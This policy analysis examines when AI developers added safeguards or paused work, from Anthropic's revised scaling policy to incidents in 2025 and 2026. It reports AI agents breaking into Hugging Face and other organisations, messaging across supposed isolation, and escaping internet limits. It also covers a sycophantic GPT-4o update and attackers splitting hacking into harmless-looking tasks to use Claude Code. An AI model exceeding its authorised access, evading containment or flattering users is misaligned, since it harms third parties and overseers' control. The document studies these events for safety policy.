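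This reasoning is sensible for one company but can go wrong when several use it. If an unprotected model from one developer raises the yearly chance of a biological attack by one percentage point, a second developer that removes its safeguards might add only 0.1 points, because attackers can already use the first model. A third would add even less, so both can truthfully call their contributions small. But once all three have removed their safeguards, the first developer can no longer undo the added risk by restoring its own, because attackers can use the other two models.

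OpenAI's condition that its safeguards stay stronger than the rival's limits this slide but doesn't prevent it, since safeguards can meet that condition and still be weak. When OpenAI introduced the rival clause, Fortune (2025) reported criticism of it and of the company's decision to make testing for political disinformation voluntary. As of June 2026, OpenAI is not known to have used the clause. The clause requires OpenAI to announce any such change, so researchers would learn when it relaxed its safeguards and which competitor prompted it.

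### Why Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause

Anthropic originally committed to pausing development and release if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next capability level, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains. Version 3.0 of the policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed that general commitment.

The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals' actions from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The company now promises to delay in two situations, both involving only "highly capable" models. Version 3.0 defined these as models able to compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one.

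In the first situation, Anthropic has such a model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It will then delay until it can make a strong argument that the catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. In the second, it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a similarly strong argument. It will then delay until its own safety measures are at least as good as theirs.

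That does not cover a close race in which at least one competitor is careless. A pause would arguably matter most in such a race, but a company that paused alone would also lose the most and might achieve the least. Anthropic's chief executive thinks the American lead over China is short, so the company may rarely be able to show that it is far enough ahead for the first promise to apply.

Anthropic gives three reasons for the change. The first is that capability thresholds were harder to recognise than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing those tests did not prove that the risk was high. Laboratory trials took so long that stronger models were available by the time they finished. Anthropic had still added safeguards in such cases, but with uncertain results it had little evidence to offer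 when it asked governments and competitors to act too.

Its second reason is political. Anthropic had hoped that evidence of dangerous capabilities would persuade governments to regulate, but found that they had moved slowly and had come to care more about competitiveness and economic growth.

Third, Anthropic doubted that it could meet the highest requirements alone. It cites a report by the research institute RAND that described protection against the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible" and likely to need help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have kept its pledge by defining the higher levels so loosely that it was sure to meet them, but it thought that would defeat the purpose.

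All three reflect a fear that a pause by one developer would let the least careful companies set the pace. Anthropic concedes that this situation "has not yet arisen". The change was therefore anticipatory, although people usually think of anticipatory changes as tightening safety rules. The company expected future safeguards to be difficult and expensive, and weakened its promise before it had to keep it. A forecast of faster progress could have the same effect at other developers, because they would have to keep expensive promises sooner.

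Critics replied that a promise matters most when it is hard to keep. Chris Painter, METR's policy director, saw an early draft of the new policy and found the change understandable. But he worried that without clear thresholds, danger could increase gradually, with no single moment that alarmed people. Defenders of the new policy point out that Anthropic had always been able to revise the old one, so it was never as binding as many people believed.

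Anthropic also added duties that require it to explain its decisions but not to stop development. It must publish a Risk Report every three to six months, and get an outside review if a report covers highly capable models and leaves out important information. If it relies heavily on the argument that rivals pose similar risks, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to protect the company's public mission, must approve the report.

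The thresholds that remain have also been difficult to define. Anthropic revised its definition of the automated AI research threshold in April and again in July 2026, when it said the threshold had "proven difficult to operationalize". OpenAI had a similar problem with Critical, its highest level. It had expected to update its framework before any model reached that level, but Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that it was still rewriting the framework in August, after concluding that its Astra model might have reached Critical in hacking.

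Anthropic restricted Mythos six weeks after dropping its general pledge, which is evidence against the view that the written promise restrained the company. But the decision does not show that the pledge was unnecessary, because Anthropic could have chosen not to restrict the model, whereas the old policy was meant to apply even when its managers would have preferred to go ahead.

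## When have safeguards followed harm to users or misuse?

Anthropic restricted Mythos before the public could misuse it. In other cases, developers changed a product only after it had harmed people or someone had used it to harm them. Five well-documented cases date from early 2024 to January 2026. Two involve OpenAI's ChatGPT, and the other three involve Character.AI's chatbots, Grok and Anthropic's Claude.

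Many of the dates and internal details come from court filings. A complaint contains one side's allegations and leaves out what would help the defendant, while company blog posts tend to favour the company.

### The over-flattering version of ChatGPT

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. It was noticeably more sycophantic, flattering people and agreeing with them too readily. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI admitted that the model also fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

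During training, a model learns to give answers that earn high scores. For this update, OpenAI added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People often prefer agreeable answers, so the new score probably weakened the influence of the main score, which had been limiting flattery.

The update had passed OpenAI's usual tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. But some of the expert staff who test each model by hand thought it felt slightly off. Managers gave more weight to the test results and released it. OpenAI later called this the wrong decision.

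Accounts differ on how vague the complaint was. OpenAI wrote that nobody had explicitly flagged sycophancy during the hands-on testing. But Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, cite three employees who said the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a Slack channel to discuss that problem. An earlier sign came in March, when Sam Altman received strange emails from people who believed ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had, and asked colleagues to look into it.

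OpenAI changed the model's instructions on the night of 27 April and began withdrawing the update the next day. It went back to a version from late March, which Altman also considered too sycophantic. An even older version would have been less flattering but worse at mathematics, science and coding.

The safeguard OpenAI lacked was a test for sycophancy before each launch. It already had researchers working on related problems, but their work was not yet part of the launch process. Anthropic developed such a test in 2022, so OpenAI could almost certainly have had one by 2025.

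### ChatGPT's parental controls

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide on 11 April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI on 26 August, alleging in their *Complaint* (2025) that ChatGPT gave him information about suicide methods and drew him away from his family. On 29 September OpenAI launched parental controls, which it described in *Introducing parental controls* (2025). Parents can link their account to their child's, set hours when ChatGPT is unavailable, and receive an alert if OpenAI's reviewers see signs of acute distress.

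OpenAI had probably started some of the work on these controls before the lawsuit, even though they look like a reaction to it. In *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025), published a week after the suit, the company said it had begun building family features "earlier this year", without naming a month. On the day of the suit, in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), OpenAI also said it had planned to write about the subject after its next major update, but was doing so sooner because of "recent heartbreaking cases". Public attention to these cases therefore brought forward the disclosure, but nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether it also brought forward the controls.

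It is also unclear when OpenAI learned of the death. Adam's parents say that ChatGPT's role would have stayed hidden if they had not searched his devices. They also allege that OpenAI's automated moderation flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, 23 of them with more than 90% confidence. The number flagged each week allegedly rose from two or three in December to more than 20 in April. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI's investigators were looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, and did not yet search conversations for signs of self-harm. If both accounts are right, OpenAI's software detected signs of self-harm that the company had not asked its investigators to look for.

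OpenAI's staff had seen a similar danger in 2020, when the company supplied its language model to Replika, an app that offers AI companions. Gretchen Krueger, a policy researcher at OpenAI, tested how the model handled questions about suicidal thoughts and eating disorders, and sometimes got disturbing, detailed guidance. She later said some harm to users "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen". OpenAI and Replika stopped working together, and in 2021 OpenAI banned developers from using its models for adult content.

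In their *First Amended Complaint*, the Raines argue that OpenAI later made ChatGPT less safe by changing its written rules. From July 2022 the rules required ChatGPT to refuse requests for self-harm content. In May 2024, five days before GPT-4o's launch, new rules told it to offer support and crisis resources but not to "change or quit the conversation". In February 2025 OpenAI moved self-harm from its list of disallowed content to a section urging extra care.

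OpenAI may have had a good reason for the first change, since a flat refusal could leave a distressed person feeling rejected. It says it has trained its models not to give self-harm instructions since early 2023. But its tests appear to have missed a weakness in longer conversations. According to the amended complaint, GPT-4o scored 100% on preventing self-harm instructions when testers sent a single message, but 73.5% when OpenAI later tested whole conversations. Testing whole conversations before launch would have taken more time but no new technology.

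Parental controls might not have helped the Raines, because a parent and a teenager must both agree to link their accounts. The amended complaint calls the controls superficial and cites a *Washington Post* reporter who got round them within minutes. It also claims that the controls do not alert parents when a child discusses suicide, which conflicts with OpenAI's description of its alerts.

### Character.AI and users under 18

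Character.AI lets people talk to chatbots that play real or fictional characters. Two former Google engineers, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, founded it in 2021. Lawyers for families suing the company say the founders left Google because it had refused to release a chatbot they had built, according to Fortune (2026). If so, they brought the idea to market despite Google's caution. In August 2024 Google hired both men back and licensed some of Character.AI's technology in a $2.7 billion deal.

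Early in 2024, Google warned Character.AI that it might remove the app from its store over concerns about teenagers' safety. The company responded by strengthening its filters, Insurance Journal (2025) reports, relaying an account from an unnamed former employee. On 28 February 2024 Sewell Setzer, aged 14, died by suicide after months of intimate conversations with a chatbot. Tech Justice Law, which represents his parents, says the system failed to activate meaningful safeguards when he mentioned suicide. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued that October. Character.AI then tightened its rules three times:

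- On the day of the lawsuit, it announced measures to block sexual conversations with minors, according to eWeek's *Character.AI to Ban Romantic AI Chats for Minors*.
- In December 2024, three days after parents in Texas filed *Complaint for Strict Liability* (2024), it released more safety features, as Axios' *Character.AI releases new safety features amid second lawsuit* (2024) describes.
- On 29 October 2025, it announced that under-18s would lose open-ended chats by 25 November. Until then they could chat for at most two hours a day.

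Character.AI's first two responses came so quickly that it must either have had the features nearly ready before each lawsuit or have been able to build them in a few days. Either way, it could have released them earlier.

The ban was a bigger decision, because it cut off part of the company's audience and required a way to estimate users' ages. Character.AI planned to combine its own age checks with outside companies' tools. It could probably have started with a cruder check a year earlier, though that would have wrongly excluded some adults. MLex (2025) reports that the company's stated reasons for the ban included questions from regulators.

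### Grok's edited photographs

In August 2025 xAI, now SpaceXAI, released an image and video tool for Grok with a "spicy" mode. Within days a journalist at *The Verge* reported that the tool had produced a topless video of Taylor Swift, although the journalist had not asked for nudity. In late December the social network X, which the same company owns, made it easy to edit other people's pictures with Grok. Users produced huge numbers of sexualised images of real women, and some of children.

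On 9 January 2026 the company limited image editing through Grok on X to paying subscribers. That reduced the number of people who could abuse the tool, but left it available to anyone willing to pay. On 14 January X announced that it would stop Grok's account from editing pictures of real people to put them in bikinis and similar clothing.

xAI could have introduced a restriction of this kind much earlier, without waiting for a scientific advance. According to the Raines' amended complaint, GPT-4o had refused to make an image of a famous person for their son, who died eight months before the wave of Grok images. Such filters do make mistakes, and people find ways round them.

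### The espionage campaign that used Claude

Anthropic detected a hacking campaign in mid-September 2025. It concluded that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude Code, its programming tool, to attack about 30 organisations and had broken into a few of them. Over the next ten days, Anthropic banned the accounts it identified and alerted victims. When it disclosed the campaign on 13 November, it said it had also expanded its detection systems and developed better classifiers for malicious activity.

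Anthropic had reason to expect such an attack, because in August it had reported that a criminal had used Claude Code to steal data from at least 17 organisations and extort money from them. But the spies' attack was harder to prevent than Grok's images, because they divided it into small tasks that looked harmless and told Claude they worked for a legitimate security firm. A filter that blocked every such task would also block people who test their own defences.

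### How long did the changes take?

The table uses the earliest dated warning known for each case, so some warnings are much more specific than others. "Publicity" means the first widespread complaints or the filing of the lawsuit.

| Change | Warning | Harm or misuse | Time since warning | Time since harm | Time since publicity | Possible earlier? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update withdrawn, 28 April 2025 | Emails to Altman, March 2025 | Release began 24 April 2025 | 4 to 8 weeks | 4 days | 3 days | Yes, with a sycophancy test before launch |
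| ChatGPT parental controls, 29 September 2025 | Krueger's tests, 2020 | Death on 11 April 2025 | About 5 years | 171 days | 34 days | Probably |
| Character.AI's first new limits, 22 October 2024 | Google's warning, early 2024 | Death on 28 February 2024 | Under 10 months | 237 days | Same day | Yes |
| Character.AI's ban on open-ended chats for under-18s, 25 November 2025 | The same | The same | Under 23 months | 636 days | 399 days | Probably, with cruder age checks |
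| Grok's limit on editing real people, 14 January 2026 | Report on "spicy" mode, 5 August 2025 | Edits from late December 2025 | 162 days | About 3 weeks | About 2 weeks | Yes |
| Claude's better misuse detection, by 13 November 2025 | Report on extortion, 27 August 2025 | Campaign detected in mid-September 2025 | Up to 78 days | Up to 60 days from detection | Before publicity | Partly |

Four of the six changes came within five weeks of bad publicity. The first responses came about six to eight months after the deaths. The companies may not have known about the deaths, so the delay doesn't prove that they ignored them. A study's result could therefore depend on whether the researcher dates an incident by the death or by the publicity. In quarterly data, for example, parental controls would appear one quarter after Adam Raine's death but in the same quarter as the lawsuit.

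In the Claude case, by contrast, Anthropic found the campaign itself and acted before the public knew. Other developers may also have found and acted on misuse without announcing it, and no table could include those cases.

The warning dates involve more judgement than the others. Krueger tested an older model in 2020, and a later starting point for the parental controls would shorten the five-year gap considerably. There are so many warnings about chatbots that somebody is likely to have predicted almost any harm that occurs.

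The table also leaves out harms that early safeguards prevented. Suppose a developer foresees 20 dangers and builds safeguards against 17 of them in time, but the other three hurt people before it responds. A list of incidents would contain three late responses and no early ones, although the developer acted early on 85% of the dangers. OpenAI's split from Replika and its training against self-harm instructions may have prevented some deaths, but nobody can count them.

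The table also cannot show how often companies respond to harm, because every case in it ended with a change. It omits incidents that developers ignored and those that nobody traced to a chatbot.

### Unforeseen harm or low priority?

A safeguard may come late because nobody at the company foresaw the harm, or because somebody did and managers gave it low priority. In the spending model, the first mistake is an estimate of r that is too low. The second can occur even when the estimate is right, if managers expect others to bear the damage or want the staff and chips for something else. Both delays look the same from outside, so the best evidence for telling them apart is whether a warning reached someone with authority and what that person did about it.

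The GPT-4o update is the best-documented case of safety being given low priority. Managers knew that testers had doubts about the update but gave more weight to a favourable trial with users. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users in the trial were also more likely to come back every day, and the rate at which users returned had become an important measure of success. OpenAI admitted that people's use of ChatGPT for deeply personal advice "wasn't a primary focus" at the time. Still, the managers may have sincerely believed that the trial was better evidence than a few colleagues' impressions.

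There are signs of similar priorities elsewhere. More than a dozen AI professionals told CNBC that the industry put products ahead of research and safety checks, according to a report carried by NBC Los Angeles. In a February 2025 memo quoted in the report, Google co-founder Sergey Brin told AI staff to stop building "nanny products". The interviews are evidence about the industry's general mood, not about any decision in the table.

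Adam Raine's case is more mixed, because OpenAI's staff had foreseen the general danger but its researchers misjudged part of how it would arise. In 2024 they suspected that ChatGPT's new humanlike voice might affect users' wellbeing, and studied this with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. They surveyed more than 4,000 users and followed another 981 people for a month. Voice made no difference, but the people who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. This did not prove that heavy use was harmful, since lonely or unhappy people may use ChatGPT more. Platformer's *How chatbots could spark the next big mental health crisis* presented the findings as a warning in March 2025, only weeks before Adam died. That left too little time to develop much in response, but OpenAI could have tested long conversations at any time since ChatGPT's launch.

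Character.AI clearly knew of concerns about teenagers once Google had threatened to remove its app. Garcia (2025) went further, alleging in testimony to the US Senate that chatbot companies had intentionally designed their products to hook children. In January 2026, Google and Character.AI agreed to settle her case and others, so a trial is unlikely to test that claim. The company added filters after Google's warning, which suggests it gave safety some weight, but not enough to keep minors out of open-ended chats.

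Ignorance of the danger is the least plausible explanation in Grok's case. A journalist had publicly demonstrated the danger almost five months before the wave of edited photographs. The company also chose to offer sexual content, with "spicy" mode as a selling point, although that does not prove it expected abuse on such a scale.

Anthropic had foreseen this kind of misuse and had staff looking for it, but had not worked out how to tell a disguised attack from honest security work, so neither explanation fits the company well. This account comes largely from Anthropic itself, and outsiders cannot judge how many people it had assigned to the task.

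There is therefore more evidence that developers gave these risks low priority than that the harms surprised them, especially for GPT-4o and Grok. But this evidence is skewed by hindsight, because lawyers and journalists search for warnings once a harm has occurred. A fairer test would collect employees' warnings at the time they were written, then count how many the company acted on and how many came true.

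### Did companies do more than repair the product?

After withdrawing the GPT-4o update, OpenAI changed its launch process as well as the model. It promised that problems with a model's behaviour, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, could block future launches even when user trials looked good. It also extended its mental health safeguards to other products and age groups. Its video app, Sora, launched with parental controls on 30 September 2025. In May 2026, *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) announced that adults could name someone whom OpenAI may alert if the user seems to be in danger. OpenAI had first raised that idea 254 days earlier, on the day the Raines sued.

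In *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), OpenAI says it consulted more than 170 mental health experts and that changes to its default model reduced unsatisfactory responses by 65% to 80%. Psychiatrists at Stanford University and the nonprofit Common Sense Media found GPT-5 better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems, though it still missed harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation. These results show that OpenAI improved its safeguards, but it published no figures for the staff or money involved, so they don't show whether the share of its resources going to safety rose.

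Commercial pressure soon returned. In October 2025 the head of ChatGPT, Nick Turley, declared a "Code Orange" and told employees that the safer version was not connecting with users. One goal was to increase daily users by 5% by the end of the year. That same month, Altman said OpenAI had mitigated the serious mental health problems and could relax most restrictions. OpenAI began loosening some limits within two months of the lawsuit, though it kept adding other safeguards. By comparison, the coal mines Madsen studied took several years to lose the safety gains that followed an accident.

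Character.AI went beyond its own product by funding a new nonprofit, the AI Safety Lab, to work on the safety of AI entertainment, though the amount is not known. Anthropic's better detection also covered hacking by other customers, but did not extend beyond hacking. SpaceXAI is not known to have increased its wider safety investment because of the Grok images.

Comparing a company with its rivals reveals little about what an incident changed. Anthropic's sycophancy test shows that a company can build a safeguard without first having OpenAI's problem. Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, lists changes at the companion apps Character.AI, Nomi and Chai, including new age checks at Nomi and limits on free chats at Chai. But eSafety had questioned all three companies, so Nomi and Chai may have been responding to the regulator rather than to the lawsuits against Character.AI. Meta was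 under pressure of its own by then, because Reuters had reported in August 2025 that its rules allowed chatbots to flirt with children (Insurance Journal, *OpenAI to Bring Parental Controls in ChatGPT After Teen’s Suicide*, 2025). A difference-in-differences comparison needs similar companies that had faced neither incidents nor official scrutiny, and few chatbot companies still qualified.

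## What do the pauses and staff moves of July to November 2026 show?

After the lawsuits and complaints of 2024 to 2026, companies changed products already in public use. In the second half of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic also slowed work on unreleased models. By then AI agents, models that carry out long computer tasks by themselves, had broken into several outside organisations.

### July and August

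The attack on Hugging Face took place from 11 to 13 July, while OpenAI was testing its models' hacking ability. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. By 20 July OpenAI had traced the intrusion to its own agents, and it told the public the next day. In an investigation published on 26 August, METR found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. About 700 of those agents had joined the attack, METR found.

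On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during tests. KTVU reports that Anthropic found these cases by reviewing 141,000 test runs. On 5 August Meta disclosed a similar case involving its Muse model and blamed a set-up mistake in an outside firm's test.

OpenAI's first known restriction came on 7 August, when the company said it could not rule out that its unreleased Astra model had reached the Critical level in hacking. It also paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter controls, according to Reuters' *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra*.

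On 18 August, OpenAI announced a broader slowdown. It had paused some of the reinforcement learning meant to prepare its latest models for release for two weeks. In this stage of training, a model practises tasks and learns from its scores. OpenAI also delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, links the slowdown to an unreleased model's escape from its test environment and reports that OpenAI moved resources to safety at the same time.

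OpenAI formally rated Astra Critical on 1 September. It limited the model's full hacking abilities to a small group of testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*, and began releasing a more restricted version two days later. OpenAI's framework requires safeguards during the development of a Critical model, so the company would have had to tighten its controls on Astra even without the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI therefore had both an incident and an evaluation as reasons for the August restrictions.

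*OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026) reported on 19 August that Anthropic saw no need to pause. But on 31 August, Anthropic disclosed that it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking ability and paused its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks. Both accounts can be true if Anthropic had ruled out only a pause of its training as a whole.

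Anthropic also disclosed that it had moved about 150 product engineers to its security, reliability and privacy teams. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that researchers who normally worked on pretraining were building safeguards, and that product teams had stopped developing new features. Each team had to meet set security criteria before its members could go back to their old jobs. Fortune (2026) reports that the transfers had begun in April, about three months before the attack on Hugging Face.

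### September to November

On 6 September, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for AI companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*). The same day, OpenAI reported that its agents were doing 3.1 days of work for every day its human staff worked (Constantin, 2026, *An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research*). Amodei published his first essay on pacing the frontier on 12 September.

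OpenAI's widest pause came later that month. On 20 September an agent in a training run got past the limits on its internet access, according to Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*. OpenAI stopped that run, and by 25 September it had said it would also pause all other training, testing and running of its most capable models that involved tools. AP's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models* connects the pause to earlier incidents, in which agents had probed US government websites over the summer. Both accounts describe a reaction to incidents, but the second implies a much longer delay.

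On 28 September the public learned that OpenAI had shelved the release of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra. KTVU reports that OpenAI's researchers had raised safety concerns. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* adds that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests. The decision was a threshold response if OpenAI had designed the tests to measure that behaviour, and a reaction to incidents confined to testing if it had not.

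Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI stopped releasing models. Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September and OpenAI unveiled GPT-6 Sol minutes later, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile commentary on Amodei's proposals. On 9 November Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 to the public and Claude Mythos 5.2 to vetted organisations. "We called for pacing, not pausing," Dianne Penn, an Anthropic product manager, told CNBC.

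Anthropic's most costly restraint was a delay to pretraining, which it disclosed in its prospectus of 26 October. On 30 November, Amodei said that the work would start in January instead of November. He also said that Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models while it waits for better tools to detect misuse. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* gives no date for this pause other than that of his essay. Anthropic had also delayed the full internal use of an advanced model to allow more testing and monitoring, but continued research and development on a smaller scale, according to UA.News' *US company Anthropic delays AI model training by six weeks*.

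### How much did the companies move?

Mark Chen, a senior research executive at OpenAI, reportedly told *MIT Technology Review* in September that 5% to 10% of the company's computing power had gone to this safety effort. The figure is second-hand, and it is unclear whether it refers to all of OpenAI's computing or only the part used for research. If research used 40% of the total, for example, 5% to 10% of research computing would be only 2% to 4% of all computing. It is also unclear whether OpenAI added this computing to what its safety teams already had, and for how long.

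The timing makes the figure harder to interpret. A developer that has paused a large training run has spare chips, so lending some to a safety team displaces little other work until the run restarts. The transfer would be better evidence of a lasting change in priorities if it continued after the restart.

Constantin's report on monitoring gives another figure for OpenAI, an extra 20% of computing to run its new safety monitoring. Monitoring's share of total computing is lower than 20%. If the monitored work uses 100 units and the monitoring uses another 20, monitoring takes about 17% of the combined total. If OpenAI monitors only work that uses 30% of its computing, the monitoring adds 6% to its total use. Chen's figure may include some of the chips that run the monitors, so adding the two figures could count those chips twice.

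Anthropic has instead given staff numbers. Besides the 150 product engineers, it moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. Most came from the reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference (running finished models) teams. On 30 November the company was moving more than 100 others, including some senior technical leaders.

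The product engineers would be just under 3% of Anthropic's roughly 5,300 employees. If "dozens" means about 50 and the groups don't overlap, the company moved or was moving about 300 people, or nearly 6% of its staff.

That estimate probably overstates new safety investment. Work on reliability may mean keeping a service running, which counts as safety investment only if it also prevents harm. The product engineers could return to their old jobs once their teams met the criteria, and some may have done so before the November transfers. The share would be higher if measured against technical staff alone, but Anthropic has not said how many technical staff it has or how many people worked on safety before April.

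Even so, it is informative to know where the later transfers came from. Moving someone from a pretraining team to a safety team reduces the work done on making models more capable, whereas hiring a new safety researcher may not. If a company has 500 capability researchers and 100 safety researchers, hiring 50 more for safety raises safety's share of the research staff from 17% to 23%. Moving 50 across raises it to 25% and also cuts the capability staff by a tenth.

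### The reasons Anthropic gave

In September, Amodei wrote that faster AI progress and the attack on Hugging Face had convinced him that spending on risk prevention was no longer enough unless capabilities also advanced more slowly. He acknowledged that the attack had hurt nobody and done little economic damage, but he worried about later, more capable agents with the same faults.

He also said he had not supported a pause in 2023 because the models of that time were too weak to deceive people or act coherently by themselves, so researchers would have learned little from studying them for longer. They could learn much more from current models. By his account, a slowdown had become more useful as well as more urgent, so neither a forecast nor an incident fully explains his change of mind.

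The stated reasons for the pretraining delay changed between October and November. According to NDTV, the prospectus described the delay as a way to better protect model weights and intellectual property from theft. The prospectus also listed the delay as a risk to investors, warning that pauses could postpone revenue and leave Anthropic behind its competitors. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that on 30 November Amodei said the delay was meant both to secure the weights and to improve the model's alignment. In the November essay, he presented Anthropic's voluntary measures as showing that it believed in the rules he wanted for the whole industry.

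Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the prospectus as saying that Anthropic would admit outside evaluators but would not otherwise slow its frontier development unless the rest of the industry did too. Five weeks later, Amodei described the company's delay as a unilateral first step. The documents fit two explanations. Anthropic may have added alignment to its reasons as the work went on, or it may have had both reasons from the start and given investors the one they would accept more easily.

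Anthropic's two disclosures could describe one delay or two. The company reported a delay of "more than a month" in October and "at least six weeks" in November, which is consistent with a single delay. Two delays would total more than ten weeks. If there was only one, Anthropic decided on it by 26 October, before the month in which pretraining was due to begin.

Mathur reports that Amodei said no safety or security incident, and no credible concern that one had occurred, had prompted the delay. This suggests that the attack on Hugging Face did not directly trigger it. But in September Amodei had named that attack as one of his two reasons for slowing down, so it may still have helped raise the safety standard that the delay was meant to meet.

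### Could anyone check the original schedule?

One critic quoted by Freedom Bunker accused Anthropic of missing its pretraining schedule and presenting the failure as moral restraint. Large training runs can start late because chips are delayed or the data is not ready. The blog Tech Trenches pointed out that nobody outside the company saw the schedule, so outsiders cannot rule out the critic's explanation.

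The prospectus makes it unlikely that Amodei invented the explanation after missing the date in November. Anthropic disclosed the delay there before the planned start, and investors can sue a company if its prospectus misleads them. But managers often know months ahead that a project will be late, and the prospectus does not establish that Anthropic could have started on time.

Amodei says the delay was a serious competitive setback, because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. A company that is three months ahead would lose nearly half its lead in six weeks. Whether the delay was a setback also depends on the unseen schedule. If pretraining could not have started before January anyway, the company lost no time.

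People with access to Anthropic could settle the matter. In September Amodei called embedded evaluators the key step in verifying any commitment to slow down, and they have since begun work. They could compare dated training plans with the chips Anthropic had reserved for November. The company also says its Responsible Scaling Officer must approve a risk assessment before a more powerful training run, and records of those approvals might show when managers decided to wait. No evaluator is known to have published a confirmation.

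Even when outside evaluators get access, the public may not see the evidence. When METR studied how fast Anthropic was improving its models, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR considered most informative, according to Freedom Bunker. Anthropic may have had good commercial or security reasons, but the redactions mean readers have to trust METR's judgement.

OpenAI's pauses raise a similar problem, since the public did not see its training schedule either. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded an AI standards nonprofit, told Fortune that the temporary slowdowns were a good first step. He wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier" and said serious preventative controls still seemed to be missing.

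Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, partly accepts Anthropic's claims of sacrifice. He thinks the company sometimes makes a real sacrifice to do the right thing and sometimes doesn't, and that at other times circumstances dictate its choice in ways outsiders cannot easily see. The delay could fit any of these cases.

### Reaction to incidents

Several decisions came soon after an incident. The second column gives the date outsiders learned of each decision, so the companies may have acted earlier.

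| Decision | Known by | Latest relevant event | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI restricts internal work on Astra | 7 August | OpenAI traces the Hugging Face attack, 20 July | 18 days |
| OpenAI announces its training pauses | 18 August | The same | 29 days |
| Anthropic halts some tests and training | 31 August | Anthropic discloses its own break-ins, 30 July | 32 days |
| OpenAI pauses work on its most capable models | 25 September | An agent exceeds its limits, 20 September | 5 days |
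| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | 28 September | Internal tests | Unknown |
| Anthropic delays pretraining | 26 October | None, according to Anthropic | Not applicable |

OpenAI's September pause is the clearest reaction, if Press Trust of India reported the trigger correctly. Five days is too short for a company to have prepared much, and OpenAI said it would resume only with better safeguards. Anthropic's decision to halt tests is also easy to explain as a reaction, because its models had broken into other organisations during the same kind of tests. Fortune reports that Anthropic also blocked most outgoing internet traffic from its computing clusters by default. That safeguard closely fits the incidents, though it would also make a model's weights harder to steal.

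The April transfers do not fit the incident explanation, because the first product engineers moved before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face and before Anthropic disclosed its own break-ins at the end of July. Anthropic was restricting Mythos in April because of the model's hacking ability, so the early moves were more likely a response to a capability threshold. The number of engineers who moved before July is unknown, and the incidents could have increased the total later.

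The pretraining delay only partly fits the view that safety spending responds to incidents. It came three months after the attack, Amodei denied that an incident had prompted it, and the prospectus gave protection against theft as the reason. Theft is a different problem from agents leaving a test environment, although highly restricted computing clusters could help with both.

In late July the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, recorded 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 test runs, and Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, according to Freedom Bunker. If Anthropic learned of these results in August, it had another reason to restrict training that month, and the dates don't show whether it was responding to the results, to its own break-ins, or to both.

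### Anticipation of faster progress

On 5 June, before the attack, Anthropic called for frontier developers to slow down together because self-improving AI might develop faster than society could manage, according to The Next Web. Several of its autumn measures also concern dangers that have not yet appeared. For example, the 14-day wait before a new frontier model can help build its successor is a small precaution against AI improving itself without people, which Amodei says current models cannot yet do.

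The dates in June also count against this explanation. Anthropic did not pause unilaterally, and four days after its warning it released Claude Fable 5, a version of Mythos with safeguards. So a forecast of rapid progress was not enough, at that point, to make the company hold back a release. Pachocki had expected very capable AI since mid-2023, when, he recalls in *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026), early results convinced him he would see machines "meaningfully smarter than ourselves" in his lifetime. OpenAI's large pauses came three years later, within weeks of an attack by its own agents.

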